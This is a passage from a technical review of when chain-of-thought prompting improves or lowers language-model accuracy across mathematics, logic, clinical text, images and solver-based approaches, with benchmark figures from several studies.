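Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found the same problem more widely. They compared zero-shot and few-shot chain of thought on GSM8K and MATH, mostly with newer models. Common scoring programs for GSM8K take the last number in a reply as the answer, but zero-shot replies often put the answer in a marked box and may mention other numbers after it. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number instead, recent strong models such as Qwen 2.5 usually did as well or better without examples. Replacing half of the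 text in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm. Examples improved the reasoning of weaker or older models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B.

Most of the non-mathematical datasets are multiple choice, while GSM8K and MATH require short answers, so answer format could also affect how much chain of thought helps. Requiring a short answer is not enough to produce a gain, because chain of thought lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points on MuSiQue, which requires short answers but involves little calculation. Sprague and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each MuSiQue answer meant the same as the correct one, since a name or phrase can take several forms.

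BiGGen Bench asks for longer, free-form replies. Sprague and colleagues asked each model either to reply at once or to plan its reply first. GPT-4o mini rated the replies from 1 to 5 without seeing the plans. Planning raised the share of replies that scored at least 4 by only 0.8 percentage points on average, but the results for individual models ranged from a loss of 23.7 points for Qwen 2 7B to a gain of 12.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark includes mathematics, but a free-form reply can contain its own working even when the model has not planned it, which may explain the small average gain. The comparison is therefore between reasoning with and without a plan, unlike the comparison on GSM8K.

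### Team allocation

Worked examples changed the conclusion only on the third part of MuSR. Each story there describes three people and two tasks, so two of the people have to share a task. The program that generates the puzzles gives each person a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each task, and each pair a score for teamwork. The best assignment has the highest total.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cal have to cook and drive, and that only one of them can cook:

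- If Ana cooks, she scores 2. Ben and Cal score 1 and 2 for driving and 0 for teamwork, which makes a total of 5.
- If Ben cooks, he scores 1. Ana and Cal score 2 each for driving and 2 for teamwork, which makes 7.
- If Cal cooks, he scores 0. Ana and Ben score 2 and 1 for driving and 0 for teamwork, which makes 3.

Ben should cook, even though Ana is better at it. The stories never state the scores, so the reader has to infer them from details such as an old disagreement between two colleagues.

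With zero-shot prompts, chain of thought lowered accuracy on these puzzles for 10 of the 14 models, and the average loss was 2.6 points. One worked example reversed this for several of them. Gemini 1.5 Flash had lost 6.4 points without an example, but with one it scored 54.4 percent when answering directly and 90.0 percent with chain of thought. Llama 3.1 70B went from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 25.6. Across the nine models that Sprague and colleagues tested with and without the example, an average loss of 5.1 points became a gain of 10.0. Qwen 2 72B, however, still lost 10.4 points with the example.

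Sprague and colleagues think the last step is hard to follow in the instructions and clearer in the example. Results from the original *MuSR* paper support this. On team allocation, GPT-4 scored 64.0 percent with no request to reason and 64.4 percent when asked to think step by step. A description of the strategy raised this to 68.4 percent, and adding one solved example raised it to 88.4 percent. The description mentioned skills and teamwork but did not tell the model to add up scores.

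The few-shot gain on these puzzles is therefore hard to interpret. The example in the chain-of-thought prompt demonstrates the method, while the one in the direct prompt contains only an answer, so chain of thought gives the model more information about the task as well as more room to work. A fairer test would explain the scoring in both prompts. I would still expect chain of thought to do better, because the model has to calculate and compare three totals, and most models in the experiment were poor at arithmetic when they answered directly.

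### Applying the results to newer models

These gains may be larger or smaller in current models, which are much more capable than any of the 14. The results suggest that as models improve, the gain grows on some tasks and shrinks on others.

On soft reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each gained 8.1 points, and no other model gained more than 3.8. Both were among the strongest models at the time. Unreadable direct answers on the LSAT account for some of GPT-4o's gain, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost no unreadable answers on that test. It also gained 17.2 points on team allocation without a worked example, so it may have inferred the method from the instructions. Stronger models might therefore benefit more on tasks that combine everyday inference with a rule.

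The opposite happened on StrategyQA, where models that already answered well gained little. On GSM8K, too, there is less room for improvement as direct answers get better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2 percent directly and 96.1 percent with chain of thought. Its gain of 33.9 points was about half that of Llama 3.1 8B. A newer model that scored above 66.1 percent directly would gain less than 33.9 points, even if it scored 100 percent with chain of thought.

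## Later comparisons on classification, clinical text and images

That experiment tested older models, mostly on exam questions, puzzles and short questions about everyday life. Later studies made similar comparisons with newer models, medical records and images. These studies also found that chain of thought helps most with mathematics and logic, but several found tasks where it clearly lowers accuracy.

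### Seven models on 15 benchmarks

In *When Should LLMs Reason?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. Only Llama 3.1 8B had also been in the earlier experiment. The benchmarks are nearly all the same as before, apart from MultiArith, so the study mainly tests whether the pattern holds for other models. Five have no separate reasoning mode. The other two are a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 35B, which has a reasoning mode that users can switch off.

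For direct answers, Xia and colleagues instructed the models to write only the answer. They also gave the last two models an empty block in place of their usual reasoning. The models mostly followed the instruction, and their direct replies averaged between 3 and 7 tokens. The chain-of-thought prompt was "Let's think step by step". Unreadable replies counted as wrong.

The table below shows the average, lowest and highest gain among the seven models on each benchmark, in percentage points, calculated from the scores that Xia and colleagues list.

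| Benchmark | What it tests | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 62.9 | 50.8 | 69.7 |
| MultiArith | Multi-step arithmetic | 32.6 | 3.3 | 73.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied, mostly algorithmic tasks | 19.6 | 10.4 | 30.9 |
| ContextHub, abductive | Finding explanations for observations | 17.8 | 3.0 | 33.9 |
| ContextHub, deductive | Deduction from premises | 15.5 | 2.3 | 28.9 |
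| FOLIO | Whether a conclusion follows | 12.9 | 5.3 | 20.2 |
| LSAT | Law school admission test | 4.5 | −3.8 | 16.4 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 4.4 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 3.5 | −9.6 | 19.2 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 2.5 | −0.1 | 8.5 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 1.9 | −0.3 | 7.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 | −2.0 | 8.9 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 1.9 | −3.0 | 6.5 |
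| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with hidden steps | 1.6 | −11.7 | 7.2 |
| MuSR | Puzzles hidden in long stories | 1.1 | −2.1 | 5.4 |

All seven models gained on each of the first six benchmarks, by 26.9 points on average. On the other nine, the average gain was 2.6 points, and scores fell in 18 of the 63 comparisons.

Both experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B, so their results can be checked against each other. On GSM8K, it gained 66.9 points in the first experiment and 67.8 in the second. On CommonsenseQA, it lost 6.4 points in the first, apparently because many of its replies were unreadable, and gained 0.6 in the second.

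Better models do not necessarily gain less from chain of thought on mathematics. Qwen3.5 35B scored 42.8 percent on GSM8K when it answered directly and 93.6 percent with chain of thought. On MultiArith it scored 95.3 percent directly, so it could gain very little. The problems in MultiArith are simpler, and the model can probably solve most of them without writing out the steps.

GPQA was uninformative in the earlier experiment because the models were close to guessing with either prompt. In the later comparison, four of the seven models gained between 8.7 and 19.2 points on it, including Qwen3.5 35B, which went from 60.9 to 75.7 percent. The other three lost 9 to 10 points and ended between 25 and 30 percent, where guessing would get 25. Some of these losses may be due to replies being cut off. The two Llama models were limited to 2,048 tokens per reply, and their chains of thought on GPQA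 averaged 767 and 1,006 tokens, so some probably reached the limit before giving an answer.

On the LSAT, the three models that averaged more than 1,500 tokens with chain of thought gained 11.7 to 16.4 points, while the four that averaged about 420 to 550 tokens all lost accuracy. The models also differ in their training, so response length may not be the cause of the difference. Still, the small gain on the LSAT in the earlier experiment may have been due more to the models than to the test.

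On StrategyQA, by contrast, the two models that were best at answering directly did worse with chain of thought. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 74.4 to 68.7 percent and Qwen3.5 35B from 74.3 to 62.7 percent, while the other five models gained between 3.0 and 7.2 points. (The paper's text lists StrategyQA among the losses of three smaller models, but its tables show gains for all three.) Sprague and colleagues had earlier found that models with good direct answers gained little on StrategyQA. Longer reasoning has had mixed results on other everyday questions too. *BrainBench* (2026) found that it helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some questions about simple physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people think.

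Xia and colleagues also tried a third prompt, which neither asked for reasoning nor ruled it out. Most models still wrote long replies, and overall accuracy for all seven models was within about 2 points of their accuracy with chain of thought. The average gain from chain of thought would have almost disappeared with that prompt as the baseline.

### Clinical text

The largest of the later studies found mostly losses. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, ran 95 models, from under 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 87 tasks. The tasks come from BRIDGE, a benchmark that Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. There are eight types:

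- classification, such as predicting a diagnosis
- entailment
- judging how similar two texts are
- finding medical terms and labelling them
- extracting events with their details, such as timing and severity
- assigning standard medical codes
- answering patients' questions
- summarising records

With the direct prompt, models were told to give the answer in a fixed format without any explanation. The chain-of-thought prompt described the same task but instructed them to write a detailed analysis first. Each model's overall score is its average over the 87 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some tasks are scored by accuracy and others by measures such as the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference text, so a one-point drop in the overall score does not always mean a one-point drop in accuracy.

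Chain of thought lowered the overall score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest with direct answers, fell from 44.8 to 43.3. No model gained more than 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues then wrote four more pairs of prompts and tested them on four of the models. Chain of thought lowered the score every time, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, so the loss does not depend on one particular wording.

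They concluded that weaker models lose more, but this is true only as a percentage of their scores. The weakest fifth of the models lost 9.9 percent of their score on average, and the strongest fifth lost 5.8 percent. In points, the weakest models lost less, about 1.7 compared with 2.4, because their scores were so low to begin with.

These overall scores combine all the types of task, so they cannot show whether diagnosis, extraction or coding lost most. For four models, Wu and colleagues sorted individual answers into ten groups by the length of the reasoning and compared each group with direct answers to the same questions. The loss grew with length, from roughly 5 to 15 percent for GPT-4o. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, but direct answers to those questions worsened much less, so difficulty alone does not explain the result.

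The loss was smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's record. Numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory tests were more common in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that chain of thought is especially likely to lower accuracy on tasks with precise quantities and shorthand. The evidence for that is weak because they compared right and wrong chain-of-thought answers only with each other, not with direct answers. Questions with many laboratory values may be harder with either prompt.

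They also used OpenAI's o3 to check the reasoning for errors on three tasks, one on predicting deaths and two on diagnosis. It found unsupported or false statements in 7.7 percent of GPT-4o's replies and 23 to 28 percent of the other three models' replies. A clinician who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with o3's findings, and noted cases where a model treated a patient's past illness as a current one. This kind of error can make an otherwise correct diagnosis wrong.

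Two features of the study make the size of the loss uncertain. More than 30 of the 95 models are reasoning models, which may reason at length before answering directly, even when the prompt forbids an explanation. Some models also sometimes failed to give a readable answer after a chain of thought. Wu and colleagues excluded models with less than 90 percent valid replies from their analysis of medical concepts, but not from the overall scores, so unreadable replies could account for part of the loss, especially among smaller models. They are less likely to explain why nearly all the strongest models also did worse.

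### Classification, extraction and entailment

The clinical results fit the earlier finding that chain of thought does little for classification, but they support it only indirectly because the overall scores mix many kinds of task. The two meta-analyses remain more relevant for sentiment and hate speech. Sprague and colleagues found a gain of 0.7 points across a group of categories that included text classification. Park and colleagues repeated the analysis on more papers and found gains of about a point or less for classification and entailment.

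One result in *BRIDGE* seems to contradict this. Among recent models with at least 30 billion parameters, those that wrote more classified English clinical texts more accurately. But this does not show that the same model would do worse if it wrote less, because the comparison is between different models, and the ones that write most are often newer and better in other ways.

Worked examples helped much more than reasoning. Five randomly chosen examples per task raised the overall score of 91 of the 95 models, and GPT-4o's score rose from 44.2 to 52.6. Wu and colleagues found large improvements in extracting terms and events, probably because the examples clarified what to extract. For example, if a record mentions "no fever", some annotation schemes would count fever as a symptom and others would not. A model can learn which scheme applies from an example, but not by reasoning about the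 record.

Chain-of-thought prompting can greatly improve accuracy on sentences from entailment datasets if the question is about logic. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used pairs in which one sentence, A, implies the other, B. The model read "If A then it is always the case that B", followed by either "A, but it is not the case that B" or "It is not ...", and had to say whether the two statements contradicted each other. Only the first continuation creates a contradiction. On pairs from MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2 to 93.9 percent and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6 to 81.6 percent. Accuracy fell by 5.0 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3.9 points for Claude 3 Opus.

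In this task, unlike ordinary entailment, the reader does not have to decide whether A implies B. The template provides that implication, and the rest is a short logical derivation. The same sentences can therefore belong to a symbolic or non-symbolic task, depending on the question.

### Images

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chain of thought on six perception tasks, which depend on what a model sees in an image, and six reasoning tasks, which depend on what it has to work out. The study tested 14 models that read both images and text, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, but no reasoning models. The researchers obtained direct answers with prompts such as "Please generate the answer directly."

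The table gives the average gains that they report, in percentage points.

| Task | Group | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | Reasoning | 6.1 |
| Reasoning over several images | Reasoning | 4.9 |
| Scientific reasoning | Reasoning | 2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | Perception | −3.3 |
| Locating a described object | Perception | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | Perception | −4.8 |

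For logical and algorithmic puzzles, the result depended on the size of the model. Larger models often gained, and smaller ones often lost accuracy.

Chain of thought makes models worse at counting objects in pictures, even though counting is about as simple and formal as arithmetic gets. In BIG-Bench Hard, it helps models count the steps in a written list of directions. The difference is probably that a list already contains the steps as separate words, while a model has to find the objects in a picture before it can count them. If it misses a partly hidden chair, its total will be wrong even if it adds correctly.

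Jin and colleagues tested this explanation by breaking mathematical and logical problems into smaller questions. Some were about the image, such as whether two triangles are similar, and others needed only text, such as solving the resulting equation. Models scored about 20 points lower on the image questions, and those scores were more closely related to success on the whole problem. In logical reasoning, more than 80 percent of the errors the researchers examined came from mistakes about visual information.

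This may also explain why mathematics gained only 6.1 points here, compared with 27.6 in the earlier experiment on text, since writing out the algebra cannot correct a misread diagram. Another possibility is that some models reasoned even when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

When given several images, the models usually described each one in words and then reasoned from the descriptions. These descriptions work as intermediate results, like the partial sums in a calculation, which may be why this task gained nearly as much as mathematics did.

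### Tasks that chain of thought makes worse

Psychologists have found some tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, and Liu and colleagues found that chain of thought can also lower models' performance on three of them. In the first, a model saw 15 strings of letters from an artificial grammar and had to decide whether a new string followed the same hidden rules. Seven of eight models did worse with chain of thought, and GPT-4o fell from 87.5 to 64.4 percent. The paper's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares GPT-4o with a different model, o1-preview, so it is not a gain or loss in the sense used here. In the second task, models had to recognise a face among others that fit the same description. All six models scored lower with chain of thought, although one drop was not statistically significant, and GPT-4o fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent. In the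 third, models learned labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80 percent of the time, but each vehicle also had its own colour, so a model could remember the label for each colour. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn the labels with direct answers and 12.5 with chain of thought, most likely because it kept looking for a general rule instead of using the correct answers it had already seen.

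The grammar task is hard to reconcile with the idea that chain of thought helps on symbolic tasks. The hidden rules form a small formal system, and a program could easily check a string against them. But the model is not given the rules and has to infer them from a few examples. GPT-4o was evidently better at judging whether a string looked right than at explaining why. Chain of thought may therefore require both a formal system and a procedure that the model can put into words.

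### Where the pattern holds

The later results confirm the pattern most clearly for mathematics and logic in text, where every model Xia and colleagues tested gained from chain-of-thought prompting. Their commonsense results are fairly close to the 0.9-point average gain in the earlier experiment, except that DeepSeek's reasoning model gained more. The main difference from the earlier results is on difficult exam questions such as GPQA and the LSAT, where some newer models gain 10 points or more.

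More importantly, the later studies found larger losses from chain-of-thought prompting. In the experiment on 20 datasets, no dataset lost more than 1.3 points on average, which suggested that unnecessary reasoning mainly wastes time. Average losses of 3 to 5 points on visual tasks, and 23 points for GPT-4o on the artificial grammar, show that it can also make answers worse. The clinical study found losses in ordinary professional work too, although their size is less certain. It therefore makes sense to test direct answers first when using a model to label records or count objects in photographs, even if the extra computation doesn't matter.

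## Which questions gain, and which step of the solution

MMLU and MMLU-Pro mix very different questions, so an average gain doesn't show which of them benefit. Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature shared by the questions that do. They also split symbolic problem solving into planning and execution to find out where chain of thought helps.

### Questions with an equals sign

Researchers wanted a rule to identify the questions a model gets wrong when it answers directly but right when it uses a chain of thought. They trained a statistical classifier on the words and symbols in the questions and in the model's reasoning. The classifier was no more accurate than a rule that checked only whether "=" appeared in the question or the model's reasoning.

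The table below applies the rule to GPT-4o. The last column is the contribution divided by the share of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Share of questions | Contribution to the gain | Gain on these questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | With "=" | 44.1% | 17.1 | about 39 |
| | Without "=" | 55.9% | 0.6 | about 1 |
| MMLU | With "=" | 10.3% | 2.4 | about 23 |
| | Without "=" | 89.7% | 1.8 | about 2 |

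Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 17.7 points, and 17.1 of those points came from the 44.1 percent of questions that involve an equals sign. Accuracy rose by about 39 points on those questions (17.1 / 0.441) and by about 1 point on the rest. On MMLU it rose by only 4.2 points, mainly because just a tenth of the questions involve an equals sign.

The gain on a whole benchmark is a weighted average:

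gain = (share with "=" × gain on those questions) + (share without "=" × gain on the rest)

Averaged over the 14 models, questions with "=" gained about 21 points from chain of thought on MMLU and 25 on MMLU-Pro, while other questions gained about 2 on both. The overall gain was 3.6 points on MMLU and 11.7 on MMLU-Pro, mostly because MMLU-Pro has a larger share of questions with "=". With the same share, MMLU's gain would be about 9.6 points. The designer of a new "knowledge" test can therefore make chain of thought look useful or useless by choosing how many calculations to include.

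These totals are a little higher than the gains in the main experiment because Sprague and colleagues left out questions where they could not read a final answer. This matters most for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, where 13.1 percent of its chain-of-thought replies were unreadable. Leaving those questions out raises its gain from 6.8 points to 12.4.

### The 95 percent figure

The paper says that questions with "=" account for "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU, a figure near the top of a wide range. The share was 100 percent for Qwen 2 7B and 94.0 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, but no other model exceeded 79 percent, and the lowest was 9.8 percent for Llama 2 7B. The median was about 62 percent. On MMLU-Pro, the shares ran from 50.7 to 97.9 percent, with a median of about 89 percent.

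The share is lower on MMLU because nine out of ten questions have no equals sign, so small gains on them add up. The share is also unstable when the total gain is small. Llama 3.1 70B gained only 1.9 points on MMLU, so a change of 0.1 points in either group would move its share by several percentage points. Qwen 2 7B gained 3.0 points on questions with "=" and lost 0.5 on the others, so its share reached 100 percent.

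Llama 2 7B does not fit the rule on MMLU, where it gained about 6 points on both kinds of question. As on MATH, it probably made too many calculation mistakes to benefit much from writing out the steps, but that does not explain why it gained on the other questions.

The average gain per question is a better summary than the share of the total gain. On both benchmarks, questions containing "=" gained on average more than ten times as much from chain-of-thought prompting as other questions did.

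### Why the rule cannot be used in advance

The rule depends on the model's reasoning, so nobody can use it to decide in advance whether a model should reason. The problem about the cafeteria's apples, for example, contains no equals sign. The symbol appears only when the model is already reasoning and writes "23 − 20 = 3".

The same question can also fall into different groups for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the share of questions with "=" was 35.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 44.1 percent for GPT-4o. Some of this difference comes from the unreadable replies, but models also write their solutions differently. A model may write an equation only when it has seen how to calculate the answer. If so, the presence of "=" depends on whether the model knows how to approach the question, as well as whether the question needs mathematics.

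A practical rule for when to use chain of thought would have to rely on the question alone, and the question's subject can be a poor guide. On MMLU-Pro, chain of thought improved Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy as much in business (from 44.0 to 67.8 percent) as in mathematics (from 44.5 to 68.3), because many of the business questions involve calculations about money. Results for subjects with few questions are also noisy. Medical genetics was among the three MMLU subjects in which chain of thought removed the largest share of the same model's errors, but this was a drop from 7 errors to 3 on only 100 questions.

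### Separating planning from execution

The equals sign suggests that calculation improves, but a model also has to work out which calculation to do. Sprague and colleagues call this step planning. The model extracts the variables from the question and states how they relate. In execution, it works through the plan to get the answer.

In one example, Courtney said that there were 48 people in a crowd, and Kelly said that Courtney had overstated the number by 20 percent. To find the actual number, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, which a model can write as a short Python program. Executing the program gives 40. A model that multiplies 48 by 0.8 has made a planning error, and one that sets up the right division but gets 42 has made an execution error.

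They tested four models in five settings, all with worked examples in the prompt. Two were direct answers and ordinary chain of thought, and the other three began with a plan:

- **Plan, then direct answer:** the model writes a formal plan and immediately states the result.
- **Plan, then reasoning:** the model writes a formal plan and works through it step by step.
- **Plan, then solver:** the model writes a formal plan and a conventional program runs it.

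The plans were Python programs for mathematics and, for logic, formal statements that Z3, an automated theorem prover, could check. A plan that would not run counted as wrong in mathematics and as a random guess in logic.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K are the clearest. The model scored 20.1 percent with direct answers and 19.6 percent when it wrote a plan first, so the plan alone did not help. It scored 78.7 percent when it also worked through the plan. When it wrote its plans as programs and Python ran them, the score was 80.3 percent, so most of the plans were good enough. The prompts for the Python runs differed slightly from those for the other plans, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of 60 points. The model could usually plan the calculation but could not carry it out without writing down the intermediate results.

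A plan is a kind of written reasoning, so "plan, then direct answer" is not strictly a direct answer, which makes the result more informative. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did not help a model with GSM8K. Here, even a plan that listed every operation did not help, because it contained none of their results.

The next table gives the average accuracy of the four models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini) in percent. The last column shows the share of the solver's plans that would not run.

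| Dataset | Direct | Chain of thought | Plan, then direct | Plan, then reasoning | Plan, then solver | Would not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.1 | 83.2 | 27.9 | 77.6 | 81.3 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8.1 | 38.2 | 10.4 | 38.1 | 60.1 | 3.0 |
| ContextHub, deductive | 44.1 | 61.5 | 52.8 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 14.3 |
| ContextHub, abductive | 44.0 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 15.0 |
| FOLIO | 62.3 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 58.9 | 29.3 |

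In mathematics, nearly all of the gain from chain of thought came from executing the plan. A plan alone added about 2 points on average, while chain of thought added 57 points on GSM8K and 30 on GSM8K-Hard.

The evidence from logic is weaker. On the deductive part of ContextHub, a plan alone produced half of the average gain from chain of thought. Most of that came from Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 23.0 to 55.8 percent. Its direct score was far below the other three models', so the plan may have fixed some other problem with its direct answers. On the abductive part, which asks for explanations of observations, a plan alone did as well as a full chain of thought on average. On FOLIO, chain of thought produced almost no gain, so there was little to divide between making the plan and carrying it out.

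On GSM8K, all four models did better with an ordinary chain of thought than when they had to write the whole plan first. One possible reason is that models normally plan as they go. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tests how well a model's internal state at one point in its reasoning predicts the tokens that follow. The predictions were fairly good for the next couple of tokens, then got worse, except on tasks with a regular structure. A model that calculates as it plans can use each result to choose the next step. Errors in writing Python could also explain the difference, at least for the smaller models.

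### Execution on its own

Even a good plan might contain an error, so the cleanest test of execution is to give the model the plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that didn't require the model to plan or to recall anything from training. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words, then listed some of the words and asked for the sum of their values.

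The experiment measured the longest list of words whose values each model could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. With direct answers, even very large models failed on lists of more than about six words, although they did much better when they only had to look up values or only had to add numbers. DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, failed on lists of four words, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on it, could handle more than 100. Taking a majority vote over several direct answers helped only slightly, which supports the earlier argument that voting cannot replace written steps in long calculations.

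This result also helps explain the small gains on other tasks. Sprague and colleagues point out that StrategyQA questions take several steps, but each step is easy to carry out. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, for example, a model has to find two densities and compare them, but it doesn't have to keep track of a long series of results.

Planning and execution are harder to separate in reasoning models. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) tests three of them on constraint problems, where the solution must satisfy a set of rules, such as a schedule of meetings. The models only had to translate each problem into a formal language for a solver, but they often worked on the solution too in their reasoning. This extra work was not associated with higher accuracy. If Sprague and colleagues' experiment were repeated with such models, a good score after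 "planning" could reflect a lot of hidden execution.

### Where solvers do better

If chain of thought mainly improves execution, a program built for execution, such as a symbolic solver, should do better. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such a solver. In their results, the solver beat chain of thought in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, mostly on three of the five datasets.

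The solver beat chain of thought for every model on GSM8K-Hard, by 18 to 26 points. Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.9 percent with Python as the solver and 32.4 percent with chain of thought. The solver also did better in seven of the eight comparisons on ContextHub, often by 20 points or more. The exception was GPT-4o mini on the abductive part, where it scored 76.9 percent with chain of thought and 74.7 percent with the solver.

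GSM8K-Hard may favour Python, however, because Python programs produced most of its answer key. *PAL* (2022) introduced both the dataset and the method of solving these problems with Python. For 71 percent of the original GSM8K problems, a model had already written a program that gave the right answer. The researchers put a larger number into each program and recorded the new output as the correct answer. For the rest, they sampled more programs until one solved the original problem, and they worked out the last 50 answers by hand. They checked 25 of the programs and found no errors, but a program that gives the right answer for the original numbers can still give a wrong one for the new numbers. Larger numbers can also lead to absurd results, such as a negative number of apples. A Python program would output such a result, while a model that reasons in words might try to correct it.

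On GSM8K itself, chain of thought scored higher than the Python solver for three of the four models. The numbers are small enough for a good model to handle, so Python has few calculation errors to correct, and translating the problem into a program can introduce new errors. The exception was Mistral 7B, the weakest of the four, which scored 59.8 percent with Python and 56.2 percent with chain of thought.

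*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o. Without worked examples, the model scored 94.6 percent on GSM8K with chain of thought and 87.7 percent with Python. On the version with larger numbers, it scored 69.1 percent with chain of thought and 75.7 percent with Python. Python's 6.6-point lead there is much smaller than the 18 to 26 points above, perhaps because GPT-4o is better at arithmetic. CodeLlama 13B, a weaker model, did better with Python even on ordinary GSM8K.

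Their largest difference was on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. With six houses and six features, such as colour and pet, each feature can be arranged in 720 ways, so there are about 10<sup>17</sup> combinations. A conventional program can try a value, detect a contradiction and go back. GPT-4o mostly tried to deduce the answer from the clues without trial and error. It averaged 28.2 percent with chain of thought, 38.1 percent when it wrote Python without a worked example, and 71.7 percent when it wrote Python with one. The 38.1 percent result is the fairer comparison with chain of thought, because part of the larger improvement is due to the example.

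On EntailmentBank, where the task is to combine facts into a conclusion, chain of thought scored 81.8 percent, while programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, scored 27.4 percent. Ordinary sentences leave a lot unsaid. Told that all dogs are mammals and asked whether a puppy is a mammal, a person or a language model fills in that puppies are dogs, but a logic program cannot reach the conclusion unless that rule is written down. He and Wang concluded that solvers help when a problem leaves little unsaid but has many possibilities to search.

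### Why solvers struggled on FOLIO

Chain of thought outperformed the solver for all four models on FOLIO, even though a logic benchmark should suit a solver. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes two ways a translation can fail. The program may not run, or it may run but describe the wrong problem.

On FOLIO, some plans would not run, and others ran but gave the wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, 28.6 percent of the plans would not run. Random guesses among the three possible answers (true, false or uncertain) would get a third of those questions right, which accounts for about 9.5 of the 54.2 points the model scored with the solver. The other 44.7 points came from the 71.4 percent of plans that ran, so about 63 percent of those gave the right answer. The same calculation gives 62 to 77 percent across the four models, higher than each model's overall score with chain of thought. This comparison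 somewhat favors the solver, because plans are more likely to run on easy questions. Still, plans that would not run seem to be the main reason the solver scored lower than chain of thought.

Some of these failures are easy to fix. He and Wang returned the error message to the model and let it try again, up to ten times. On GSM-Hard, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's Prolog programs from 49 to 71 percent when the model was given no worked example. Retrying does not help when a program runs but describes the wrong problem, because there is no error message.

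Recent models still have difficulty translating some logic problems for a theorem prover. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested five of them, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on four logic benchmarks. On FOLIO, the models averaged 80.0 percent when they gave only a label, 80.9 with chain of thought and 77.5 when they translated the whole problem for a prover. Using the prover gave better results than chain of thought on ProofWriter (97.2 percent against 87.0) and ProverQA (71.5 against 65.0). ProofWriter is easy to translate, whereas FOLIO's premises are more varied, and one badly translated premise can stop the whole program from running.

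*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports the opposite result for FOLIO, where translating problems to Z3 beat chain of thought. It used a version of the dataset that its researchers had checked and repaired with a solver, so errors in the original answers may explain part of the solver's poor record. But the repairs may also favour solvers, much as GSM8K-Hard may favour Python.

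Canoğlu and Qara got the best results by combining the two approaches. The model proposed a proof in small steps, and the prover checked each step separately, so one bad translation no longer invalidated the rest. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover tried to finish the proof from the premises and the steps it had confirmed. This raised average accuracy to 88.4 percent on FOLIO and 78.8 percent on ProverQA. Across all the benchmarks, it corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. The models had often derived useful facts but stopped before reaching the conclusion, which is a failure of execution.

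### Serial computation

Part of this pattern fits the theory, made precise by Li and colleagues, that writing out steps allows longer serial computation. The theory suggests large gains when each result depends on the one before, as in a long calculation, and small gains when there is no such dependence, as in most everyday questions.

But the theory does not predict that models should fail as early as they do. The proofs concern inputs that grow without limit while the network's depth stays fixed, and a GSM8K problem takes only a few steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculated upper bounds on how many simple operations Google's Gemma 3 models could perform one after another before writing a token. The bound was 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. A real model may use only a small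 part of this capacity, but the limit is clearly higher than a handful of additions.

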